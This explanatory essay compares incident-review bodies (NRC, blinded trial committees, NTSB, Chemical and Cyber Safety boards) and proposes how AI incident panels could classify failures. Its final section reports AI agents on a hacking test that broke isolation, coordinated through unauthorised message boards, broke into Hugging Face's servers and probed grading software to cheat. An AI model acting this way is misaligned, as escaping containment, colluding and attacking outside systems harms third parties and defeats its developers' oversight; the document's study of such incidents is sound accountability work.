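The first decision is preliminary. NRC writes to the owner, which has ten days to say whether it will respond and 40 days to do so, either in writing or at a conference with NRC staff. The public can watch the conference but not take part, and conferences about security are closed. If the analysts can't tell which of several bands the finding belongs in, NRC can provisionally call it "greater than green" and tell the owner what information would settle the question. An owner that declines to respond gives up its right to appeal.

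A case at V.C. Summer, a plant in South Carolina, shows how much an owner's response can change a finding. In October 2023 NRC proposed a yellow finding because the owner, Dominion Energy, had failed to fix a problem with cracks in the fuel pipes of a backup diesel generator. The American Nuclear Society reported that the problem went back two decades. It also cited Lochbaum's count of only seven yellow findings since 2009. Dominion supplied more information at a conference and, according to Newsday (2023), showed that the generator could still run for six hours in an emergency. In December NRC lowered the finding to white.

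The downgrade may well have been correct, since six hours of power could make a difference in an emergency. But the owner has a strong incentive to look for facts that lower the colour, and nobody at a conference is assigned to look for facts that would raise it. Over many cases, this could push colours down even if every fact that owners present is true.

NRC aims to reach a final decision within 255 days of identifying the problem. NRC (2024) then gives the owner 30 days to contest the colour, on narrow grounds. The owner can argue that NRC's staff departed from their own guidance, that they ignored equipment or procedures the owner had told them about, or that new information is available which the owner had already said it was preparing. It cannot appeal against the assumptions in NRC's risk model if the staff explained in writing why they rejected the owner's view. Because models can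 differ tenfold, an appeal on those grounds could easily repeat the original argument.

The appeal panel has at least two technical experts and an enforcement specialist, but only one member has to be new to the case. It can recommend a higher colour as well as a lower one. The panel reports its conclusions to the managers who approved the original colour, and the head of the regional office and a director at headquarters make the final decision. An appeal may catch a mistake, but it offers only weak protection against a bias that NRC's managers share.

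Only the plant's owner can appeal. Inspectors who disagree with an early screening result can have a review board look at it, but a neighbour who thinks a white finding should be yellow has no equivalent right.

### Committees that do not know who took the drug

In a clinical trial, researchers give a treatment to randomly chosen patients and compare them with the others. Some outcomes, such as death from any cause, need little interpretation, but deciding whether a patient's chest pain was a heart attack takes judgment. Researchers running large trials often leave such decisions to an endpoint committee, a group of doctors who do not treat the patients.

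Before the committee starts work, the researchers write a charter that defines each kind of event and the evidence it requires. When a hospital reports a possible heart attack, staff collect the test results and doctors' notes and remove anything that shows which treatment the patient received. Two committee members then read the file separately and record their decisions. If they disagree, a third member or the whole committee decides.

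The charter serves much the same purpose as NRC's colour bands, but NRC has no equivalent of the blinded file. Blinding helps even when nobody has money at stake, because a reviewing doctor who believes in the drug cannot favour it without knowing which patients took it.

The best evidence that blinding matters comes from trials in which the same patients were judged by both blinded assessors, who did not know the treatment, and unblinded ones. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 such trials with yes-or-no outcomes that required judgment. It compared the treatment's apparent effect under the two kinds of assessor as a ratio, where 1 means no difference and a lower value means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), a result also reported in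 *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*.

A few changed decisions can produce a bias of this size. Suppose 100 patients take a drug that does nothing, 100 take a placebo, and blinded assessors find 20 bad outcomes in each group. If unblinded assessors overlook three bad outcomes in the drug group and find three extra ones in the placebo group, the counts become 17 and 23. The two sets of assessors still agree on 97% of the patients, but the odds ratio falls from 1 to 0.69, which makes the drug appear fairly effective.

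Other studies found no effect. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes and got a ratio of 1.01. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 for drug harms, with hardly any difference for subjective harms. These studies mostly compared different trials, which differ in many ways besides blinding. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, therefore treated comparisons within the same trial as more reliable, and concluded from three such studies that unblinded assessors probably do exaggerate benefits.

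Even if blinding helps, a central committee may add little further benefit. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment on treatment effect estimates* (Ndounga Diakou and colleagues, 2016) covers 47 trials in which both a committee and the doctors on site judged the outcomes. On average, the treatment effect estimated from the committee's judgements was the same as the one estimated from the doctors' judgements (a ratio of 1.00). One likely reason is that many trials also hide the treatment from the doctors on site, so the committee has no bias to correct.

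This result is less discouraging for incident adjudication than it appears. A trial measures the difference between two groups, so a doctor's mistakes may hardly affect it if they are equally common in both. A committee could correct dozens of such mistakes without changing the average. A panel classifying a safety incident has no second group to cancel out its errors, and each wrong label can lead to the release of a dangerous system or delay a safe one.

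A blinded committee also depends on the people who send it the files. In RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone with 4,447 patients, the patients and their doctors knew who was taking the drug, but the endpoint committee did not. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, examined case files and argued that the trial's staff had handled cases in ways that favoured rosiglitazone, and that some of these cases never reached the committee. The agency had the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, commission a team at Duke University to judge the events again.

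The new team largely confirmed the old result. In *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (2013), Mahaffey and colleagues reported that the rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke with rosiglitazone was 0.95 times the rate with the comparison drugs, compared with 0.93 in the original analysis. Neither figure differed reliably from 1. Marciniak's concern was still reasonable, because until somebody rechecked the files, outsiders could not know whether the selection of cases had distorted the result.

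### Twenty disagreements in a hundred

Suppose two reviewers separately read the files of 100 events. Both call 20 of them failures and 60 acceptable. They disagree about the other 20, with each reviewer calling a different ten of them failures. They agree on 80% of the events, which sounds good.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Each reviewer calls 30% of the events failures and 70% acceptable. If they assigned those labels at random, both would say "failure" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and "acceptable" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58% of the events. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the remaining agreement that the reviewers actually achieve:

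kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no more than chance. These two reviewers get only about half of the way.

Either reviewer, deciding the cases alone, would report 30 failures, but the other would have accepted ten of them. Comparing totals would not reveal this disagreement. An operator with a borderline case would therefore gain a lot from choosing who reads it, which is a reason to assign reviewers at random.

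The voting rule also affects the number of failures. If one vote is enough to declare a failure, 40 of the 100 events are failures, but if both reviewers have to agree, only 20 are. Bringing in a third reader for the disputed cases gives a number in between, but that one person decides a fifth of the events. A panel should at least publish how often its reviewers disagreed, so that people can distinguish a clear failure from one that depended on a single vote.

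Raw agreement is even less informative when failures are rare, as they should be in a well-run system. Suppose the reviewers agree on two failures and 78 acceptable events, and again split the other 20 evenly. They still agree 80% of the time, but kappa falls to 0.05, which is hardly better than chance. A report that gave only the 80% would make them look as reliable as before.

Kappa also cannot show whether the reviewers are right. Two NASA engineers who had both come to see foam loss as routine might have agreed perfectly on the wrong classification.

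### What an AI incident file could hide

A clerk who has no part in the decision could prepare an AI incident file much as clinical trial staff prepare a patient's file. The clerk would take out information that the reviewers don't need to decide whether a safeguard failed. She would replace the names of the developer, the model and the employees, change dates to "day 1" and "day 4", and remove the planned release date, the revenue that depended on that date and the label the developer's staff proposed.

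A blinded file would still have to include some facts that could identify the model. A monitoring failure is more serious if the agents were able to break into other computers, so reviewers need to know what the model could do, even if the clerk leaves out its name. They also need the original logs, which may contain the names of internal tools or a model's characteristic way of writing. If the clerk edits the logs too heavily, she may remove the evidence that explains the incident.

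Blinding will often fail for the largest incidents. A reviewer who reads about agents that left a test environment and broke into a platform for AI developers will think of OpenAI and Hugging Face. There are also few leading developers, and an expert reviewer may have worked for one of them. The panel can measure the problem by asking reviewers to guess the developer after they record their decisions. With five developers in the pool, random guesses would be right about 20% of the time, so a rate of 70% would show that reviewers can often identify the developer.

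Hiding the developer's identity also prevents the panel from recognizing repeat failures, and a third identical failure at one company deserves a stronger response than a first. The panel could classify the incident from the blinded file before opening the full one. It could then change its decision, but it would have to record the change and give a reason.

People other than the operator should also be able to appeal. The engineer who reported the three-day monitoring outage described earlier might think "acceptable deviation" was far too mild a label. If her employer alone could appeal, almost every appeal would come from someone who wanted a milder one. A new panel should hear the appeal, and it should read the stripped file before it learns what the first panel decided.

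### Criteria without a core-damage number

The NRC can rate a generator and a flood barrier on the same scale because engineers broadly agree on what core damage is and have modelled the sequences of failures that lead to it. AI has no equivalent agreement or models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, is hard to detect and poses risks that people disagree about. Hatz replies that a precedent can still be useful if it shows what will not carry over. For now, calculating the probability of catastrophe to the nearest factor of ten probably will not carry over to AI.

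NRC does not always use a number. NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019) covers findings whose risk is difficult to estimate with its usual tools. Unless another rule already directs a case to these criteria, staff need a review panel's approval to use them. This makes it harder for staff to switch to a vaguer test because they dislike the number they calculated. For emergency planning, inspectors look at which requirement the owner failed to meet, and NRC treats some planning standards as more important to safety than others.

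An AI panel could combine the two ideas by listing the required safeguards in advance and counting those that still worked. An invented scale might look like this:

| Label | What the panel finds |
|---|---|
| Green | A required safeguard failed, but at least two others could still have prevented serious harm |
| White | Only one other safeguard could still have prevented it |
| Yellow | No safeguard was left, but no serious harm occurred |
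| Red | Serious harm occurred |

The monitoring tool was off during the three-day outage. If the agents had no internet access and a person checked every code change before it took effect, two safeguards might remain, and the label would be green. If the agents had internet access, only the human check would be left, and the label would be white. If nobody had checked the code either, the label would be yellow, even if the agents had done nothing wrong all weekend.

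The panel would need a rule for safeguards that can fail together. If the same software update could have disabled both the monitoring tool and the block on internet access, the two should count as one safeguard. Likewise, a second AI model that checks the first may miss the same things if the developer trained both in a similar way. The panel should also count a safeguard as failed if nobody can show that it was working. Otherwise, a developer that kept poor logs could get a better label than one that kept good ones.

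Counting safeguards is crude because it gives strong and weak ones the same weight, and the scale doesn't account for how long a failure lasted. Panels could add a rule that raises the label after a certain number of days, much as a longer outage raises the NRC's risk figure. They could also test the scale before relying on it by having several reviewers separately rate the same hundred old incidents. If the reviewers' agreement (kappa) came out near 0.5, the definitions would need more work before anyone used them to delay a release.

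## How accident investigation boards are kept independent

Good criteria don't help much if the agency applying them may have caused the accident. American aviation had this problem in the 1930s, when one federal bureau enforced the safety rules, ran the radio beacons that guided pilots, and investigated crashes.

### Why the regulator lost the job

On 6 May 1935, TWA Flight 6 crashed near Atlanta, Missouri, while low on fuel and looking for somewhere to land in fog. Five of the 13 people aboard died, including Bronson Cutting, a senator from New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce investigated and mostly blamed the airline, whose staff had let the flight continue although its radio was not working properly. TWA blamed the Bureau's navigation aids. A Senate committee under Royal Copeland then held its own inquiry and criticized the Bureau much more harshly.

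The Bureau may have been right about the radio, but the main rival explanation was a failure of its own equipment, and its own staff decided between the two. Even an accurate report would have convinced few people who did not already trust the Bureau.

In 1938 Congress gave air accident investigation to a three-member Air Safety Board that had no part in regulation. President Roosevelt abolished the board two years later in a reorganisation and handed its investigations to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Responsibility for safety rules moved to the new FAA in 1958, but the investigators stayed at the Civil Aeronautics Board.

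The NTSB dates from 1967, when Congress brought the federal transport agencies together in a new Department of Transportation. The board made its own decisions but relied on the department for administrative support. The department also included the FAA, which the board was bound to criticise more than anyone else.

An early case showed how little the board could do if the FAA ignored it. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, but the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door's lock and vents in the cabin floor. Instead of ordering them, the FAA's administrator agreed informally with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, that the company would deal with the door itself. In March 1974 the same kind of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

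Ten months later President Ford signed the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which took the NTSB out of the department. Congress wrote in the Act that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency". The board no longer shared a boss with the FAA, the agency it was criticising. Separation would not have fixed the DC-10's door, though, because the FAA could still have refused the board's recommendation.

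### Five members and a public vote

Many of the rules that protect the NTSB concern its five members. No more than three can belong to the same party, and at least three must have expertise in a field such as accident reconstruction or human factors. Their five-year terms end in different years, so a president who waits for vacancies cannot replace the whole board at once. The law lets the president remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and lawyers long took this to rule out removal for any other reason.

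When the NTSB sends its budget request to the White House, it must also send a copy to Congress. The White House can still ask Congress for less, but Congress will know what the board thought it needed.

Members vote in public on the probable cause of an accident, which also helps protect the board's independence. Staff write the draft report, and any member who wants to soften a sentence about an airline or the FAA usually has to argue for it in front of reporters and the victims' families. Lobbyists can still influence members before the meeting, but the members have to defend the result themselves.

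When the board makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board issued 131 new recommendations in 2025, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. An appendix lists the recommendations the board closed that year because the department or the Coast Guard had not responded acceptably. The list does not force anyone to act, but after another accident people can easily look up who refused which recommendations.

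### Europe's version of the rule

European Union Regulation 996/2010 requires every member state to have a permanent air accident investigation authority that is "functionally independent" of the bodies that certify aircraft, license crews, control air traffic and run airports, and of anyone else whose interests could conflict with the investigation. Investigators may not take instructions from anyone, and governments must give them enough resources to work independently.

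The European rule still allows an investigation authority to belong to a transport ministry, as France's does for administrative purposes. The American Act of 1974 would not allow that. But the European rule specifies which conflicts of interest matter, and it would have disqualified the Bureau of Air Commerce because the Bureau ran the navigation aids.

The American approach of keeping the board outside any department is probably safer when a minister wants to interfere, since a ministry that houses the investigators can limit their staffing or promotions without giving an instruction. But the president can still influence the board by choosing its members.

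Europe has a slightly better procedure for following up on recommendations. The recipient has 90 days to reply, as in the United States, but the investigators then have 60 days to state whether they find the reply adequate. Like the NTSB, they cannot compel a change.

### Experts from the companies under investigation

Manufacturers, airlines and unions lend specialists to NTSB investigations under the party system, which reintroduces some of the conflict of interest. The investigation of USAir Flight 427 shows why the board accepts this. The Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed near Pittsburgh in September 1994, killing all 132 people aboard, and the NTSB took four and a half years to explain the crash.

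Investigators suspected the valve that controlled the rudder. In 1996 a Boeing engineer, studying data from a test done for the investigation, realised that if part of the valve jammed, the rudder could move in the opposite direction to the one the pilot wanted. Outsiders might have taken years longer to notice this, or missed it. Boeing reported the result and began redesigning the valve.

Boeing argued in its submission to the board that there was no proof the valve had failed on Flight 427, and that the pilots might have moved the rudder themselves. The pilots' union argued that the aircraft was at fault. In 1999 the board concluded that the valve had most likely jammed and reversed the rudder. Each side had an interest in its own theory, but because those interests were opposed, the board heard the best case for both.

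RAND researchers were less comfortable with the arrangement in their study of the NTSB, published around the time the case ended. They pointed out that the parties most likely to help with an investigation are also the most likely to face lawsuits over the crash. The facts gathered early on can be worth a great deal of money to those parties, even though courts cannot use the board's conclusion about the cause. The rules also exclude anyone who represents claimants, so the victims' families have no expert of their own in the investigation.

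RAND wanted the NTSB, which had commissioned its study, to bring in more experts from universities, NASA and other government laboratories, so that the board would not have to rely on a manufacturer for knowledge of the manufacturer's own product. RAND was also concerned about the training of the board's own investigators, and the NTSB opened an academy in 2003 to address this. RAND did not propose abolishing the party system, and the NTSB kept it. The usual defence of the system is that NTSB staff lead every working group and that the parties watch one another.

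That defence is weaker when one company holds all the important evidence. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight with 177 people aboard. NTSB investigators determined that four bolts meant to secure the plug were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Two months into the inquiry, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing still had not given investigators the names of the 25 people on its door team. Boeing supplied the names soon afterwards, but it had no record of who had opened the plug. No airline or union could supply the missing information, because the work had happened inside Boeing's factory.

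In June 2024 a Boeing executive gave reporters details of the NTSB's investigation, which the party agreement forbids. The NTSB cut off the company's access to information the investigation produced but let it remain a party. Expelling Boeing would have deprived the board of the people who knew most about the aircraft, as Boeing presumably knew.

### A collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet coming in to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The FAA was responsible for the helicopter routes and employed the controllers. As in 1935, the government had to investigate an accident in which its own agencies were involved.

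This time a separate board, the NTSB, investigated. Within two months it found that the layout of the airspace posed an intolerable risk and issued urgent recommendations, which NTSB officials say the Secretary of Transportation acted on immediately. The board held a three-day hearing that summer and finished the investigation in January 2026. According to its news release (NTSB, 2026), it made 74 findings and 50 recommendations, supported by more than 19,000 pages of published evidence. The board traced the accident to the helicopter route and the way the FAA kept aircraft apart, and also criticised the Army.

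The Army also investigated. Its report came out in October 2026, more than eight months after the NTSB had finished, and found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). The Army criticized itself here, so the 1935 comparison should not suggest that agencies always clear themselves. But its readers already had the NTSB's evidence, which would have made a gentle report hard to believe.

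The most contested recommendation was to require aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which receives position broadcasts from other aircraft and shows pilots the traffic around them. Most aircraft in busy American airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which sends those broadcasts, but not ADS-B In. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* recounts that the NTSB has wanted the receivers to be compulsory since 2008 and that the FAA has never required them.

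In a simulation by NTSB engineers, a receiver with alerts would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. Without it, the crew had only about 19 seconds to identify the helicopter, according to the pilots' union, quoted in AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*. A simulation cannot prove that the pilots would have reacted correctly, but the first warning would have given them about 40 more seconds, which is a long time in a cockpit.

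The receiver would not have solved everything. The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) reports that the helicopter was not broadcasting its position that night, for security reasons, although it was only on a training flight. Ground stations can relay radar positions for aircraft that are not broadcasting, but less precisely. Receivers work best if military aircraft broadcast too, and this became the hardest part to settle.

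### Two bills and fifty recommendations

Since the FAA had not acted, Congress considered two competing bills. The Senate's ROTOR Act would make the FAA require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on every aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out. It would also let fewer military flights turn off their broadcasts. The House's ALERT Act covered more of the board's 50 recommendations, but its first version only required the FAA to start negotiating a rule on receivers. That rule would apply to certain aircraft and allow alternatives such as portable devices.

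The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025, and the Pentagon endorsed it. The Pentagon withdrew its support the day before the House voted in February 2026. FOX 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* quotes the Pentagon's warning of "significant unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks". The House voted 264 to 133 in favor, but the bill failed because it was one vote short of the two-thirds of those voting required under the fast-track procedure House leaders had used.

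Some of the opposition was about cost and flexibility. AVweb's *Moran, Cruz Urge House Action on ROTOR Act* reports that Sam Graves, who chairs the House transportation committee, wanted relief for private aircraft. AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act* reports that he also objected to tying aviation to one technology and complained that ROTOR ignored most of the NTSB's recommendations. These objections are reasonable. Under the threshold model described earlier, the NTSB bears none of the cost of fitting receivers, so it has little reason to ask whether the owner of a small Cessna should pay for one. Someone else has to weigh that question, and in practice it was the FAA, which had spent years saying the receivers were unnecessary.

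The NTSB defended its position on ALERT publicly. When an anonymous official told a newspaper that the board supported the bill, Homendy publicly called the claim "flat-out wrong". Two days after ROTOR failed, the board released a letter in which its members told the House committees that the board could not support ALERT as written. House lawmakers met with the board and revised the bill. In its March *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), the board accepted that the new text would require actions that, "when completed", would address its recommendations.

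This was effective but somewhat awkward, because a board that bargains over a bill's wording acquires a stake in its own recommendations and may find it harder to admit later that one was mistaken. The alternative was to stay silent while politicians claimed its support for a weaker rule.

The House passed the revised ALERT Act in April by 396 votes to 10. According to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, the victims' families warned that some of the technology the bill relied on was not ready to install, which would lead to waivers and delays. Senator Ted Cruz, who had introduced ROTOR, thought the bill still left loopholes, including for the military. In July the NTSB pressed the two chambers to reconcile their bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

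On 17 November 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement in principle. It would require civilian aircraft that must broadcast their position to carry ADS-B In as well, while the military's obligations were still under negotiation (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* reported that there was no bill text yet, though Cruz hoped to pass a bill before the end of the year.

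Eighteen years after the NTSB first asked for the receivers, and nearly two years after 67 people died, the recommendation was close to becoming law but still wasn't. It's hard to call this a success, but the delay came from the people who had the power to act, and the board did its own part well. It finished in a year, blamed two arms of the federal government, and made enough of its evidence public for pilots, families and senators to use against the agencies that disagreed.

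### A board that one memo could empty

The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to create a similar board for computer security, but with much weaker foundations. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, after Russian hackers broke into federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year.

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
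|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order |
| Members | Five, full-time, confirmed by the Senate | Up to 20, part-time, from government and industry |
| Evidence | Can issue subpoenas | Relied on voluntary cooperation |
| Protection from dismissal | Written into law, though courts now doubt it | None |

The executive order that created the US Cyber Safety Review Board told it to start with the SolarWinds attack, but the board never reviewed that attack. The Department of Homeland Security instead assigned it a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. The change had some justification, because others had already studied SolarWinds at length. But officials can easily steer a board away from an embarrassing case if it cannot choose its own cases.

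Industry members of the Cyber Safety Review Board helped reach its conclusions, whereas parties to an NTSB investigation only help gather facts. When the board examined how Chinese hackers had used Microsoft's systems to get into the email of senior American officials in 2023, its deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, recused herself because her employer competed with Microsoft. Recusal deals with the obvious conflict, but each one deprives the board of an expert, and there may be many in an industry with only a few very large companies.

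Even so, the board's 2024 report on Microsoft concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft cooperated, probably because refusing would have looked terrible for a major government supplier. A company with less to lose could have refused, and the board could not have compelled it to answer.

By the end of 2024 the board had begun investigating a larger case, Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had penetrated American telephone companies. In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the acting head of Homeland Security ended the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees, including the whole board, which left nobody to finish the inquiry. The department could do this without disputing the board's findings or repealing any law. Some proposals for AI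 incident boards borrow from this model, and those boards would have the same weakness if they relied on an executive order.

### Firing a member of the NTSB

In May 2025, the White House dismissed NTSB Vice Chair Alvin Brown, a Democrat appointed by Biden, although the board's members had seemed much safer from dismissal. Experts told the Associated Press at the time that they could not remember such a firing at the board, according to WTOP News' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026).

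On 6 March 2026 the White House fired another member, Todd Inman, a Republican whose term ran to the end of 2027. He had represented the board publicly at the scene of the Washington collision. The White House initially gave him no reason, then cited reports that he had drunk alcohol on the job, harassed staff, misused resources and missed at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied all of it and called his dismissal "a political hit job", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026).

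Nothing public shows that the dispute over the ALERT Act led to Inman's firing. The timing invited speculation because he had signed the letter against the act about a week earlier. But FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington* also notes that he had recently expressed doubts about whether ADS-B In was ready, which makes him an odd target for anyone who opposed the mandate.

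If the charges are true, they might well meet the old legal standard of neglect or malfeasance. That standard protected officials' jobs, but it also meant that a president who fired someone for cause could have to prove the cause in court. Without it, Inman may find it hard to clear his name, and the public may never learn whether the White House removed him because he did his job badly or because he was inconvenient.

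The Supreme Court made protections against removal very hard to defend in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026. Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, without claiming they had done anything wrong. The Court ruled six to three that he could, and that Congress had violated the Constitution by restricting the president's power to remove them. More than two dozen agencies have similar protections, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members*.

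Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to him so that he can answer to voters. He added that agencies free of the president often become more obedient to Congress. That is partly true of the National Transportation Safety Board, which needs Congress for its budget and sometimes for the laws that carry out its recommendations. But his accountability argument is strongest for agencies that can fine people or write binding rules, because voters lose less control when the president cannot remove an official who only gives advice.

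The Court left a little room for this reasoning, since an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" may still fall outside the rule. The opinion cites *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Court treated investigating and informing as work that need not belong to the executive. A board that only investigated accidents and published recommendations might qualify. But the NTSB also issues binding decisions on appeals from pilots and mariners whose certificates the FAA or the Coast Guard has acted against.

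So far the opening has not helped anyone at the NTSB. Brown had sued over his removal, alleging that Trump fired him because he is Black. A federal judge in Washington dismissed the case, citing the June ruling (Hoff, *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal*, 2 November 2026). Higher courts could disagree, but a related case is discouraging. Gwynne Wilcox, a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, argued that her agency was different from the FTC because it worked like a court. On 19 October the Supreme Court declined to hear her case (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*, 2026). The refusal sets no precedent, but it left in place a lower court's ruling against her.

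This matters most in cases like the Washington collision. A president has no particular reason to protect an airline that maintained its aircraft badly, but the FAA and the Army are part of his own administration. Members voting on whether those agencies caused 67 deaths now know that he can probably dismiss them for any reason. They may still vote honestly, and the January 2026 report was severe even though the White House had already fired Brown. But outsiders cannot easily tell when a member holds back.

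Replacements bring a different risk, because a new member can bring the industry's outlook onto the board even when a rule keeps parties out of the analysis. The Senate filled Brown's seat in February 2026 with John DeLeeuw, a former safety executive at American Airlines, according to ARY News' *Todd Inman* (2026). He arrived after the board had voted on the collision involving his former employer's flight. The NTSB has often had members from the industry, and a former airline safety manager has a lot of knowledge that the board needs.

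Empty seats also weaken the board. In August 2026, Ryan reported in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that Michael Graham's departure would leave three members unless someone new took office by 2 October. On a three-member board, two votes are enough to decide why an aircraft crashed. The party limit caps how many seats each party can hold but does not require anyone to fill the rest.

### The Chemical Safety Board's budget

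A government can also get rid of investigators by not paying them. The Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions and leaks at American chemical plants. Congress modelled it on the NTSB, with five seats and no power to regulate. Its budget in recent years has been about $14 million. Trump repeatedly proposed abolishing the board in his first term, but Congress kept funding it. In 2025 his administration again proposed a budget that would have closed it, this time by the end of September 2026.

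Proposals like this can do damage even if Congress rejects them, because experienced investigators may leave for steadier jobs. For more than a year from May 2020, Katherine Lemos was the only member of the board, which Congress had designed for five. She could approve reports on her own, so a public vote could no longer reveal disagreement.

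## Who controls the evidence: the outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The outside investigators of the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. They could not order the company to hand over its records, a power the Chemical Safety Board had even when it was down to one member.

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face and got into its servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced about 95% of the agents involved to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

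### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI said little at first. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. OpenAI promised a technical report and a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published a proposal on 28 July for how outsiders should investigate incidents of this kind. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, for the analysis. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra took part for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood.

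OpenAI initially invited the three from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. After they raised questions about the data, it invited them back on 5–6 and 15–16 August. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a reprint of a New York Times report, adds that they could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, where they stayed until ten each night. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models to analyse the records, worth about $400,000, which an uninvited team would have had to fund another way.

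The extra visits changed the investigators' findings. At first they had about 285 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, which was reasonable for studying the break-in but poorly suited to finding out what else the agents were doing. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, using a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Cotra told the New York Times that "our view of the incident changed in big ways" over the six days, and that the team understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, as it was free to do, the investigators would have published a less complete and partly mistaken account.

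Before the investigation, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the usual explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues corrected this too, finding that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Most were trying to learn how the scoring software worked, because they wrongly expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI could therefore have secured the answers perfectly without removing this motive.

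### What the seven questions excluded

The agreement listed seven questions the investigators could ask. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed, which was the question most likely to move some of the blame outside the company. It was still a fair question, and the answer was largely yes, because the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

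OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from 7 July or later. It chose 13 July as the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, which matches Hugging Face's own account. These limits are sensible for a study of that attack, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they got further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably better evidence of how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. His criticism carries some weight because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three investigators.

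The agreement also barred the investigators from asking whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI therefore kept control of nearly everything that came after the finding, including the decision that the problem was fixed.

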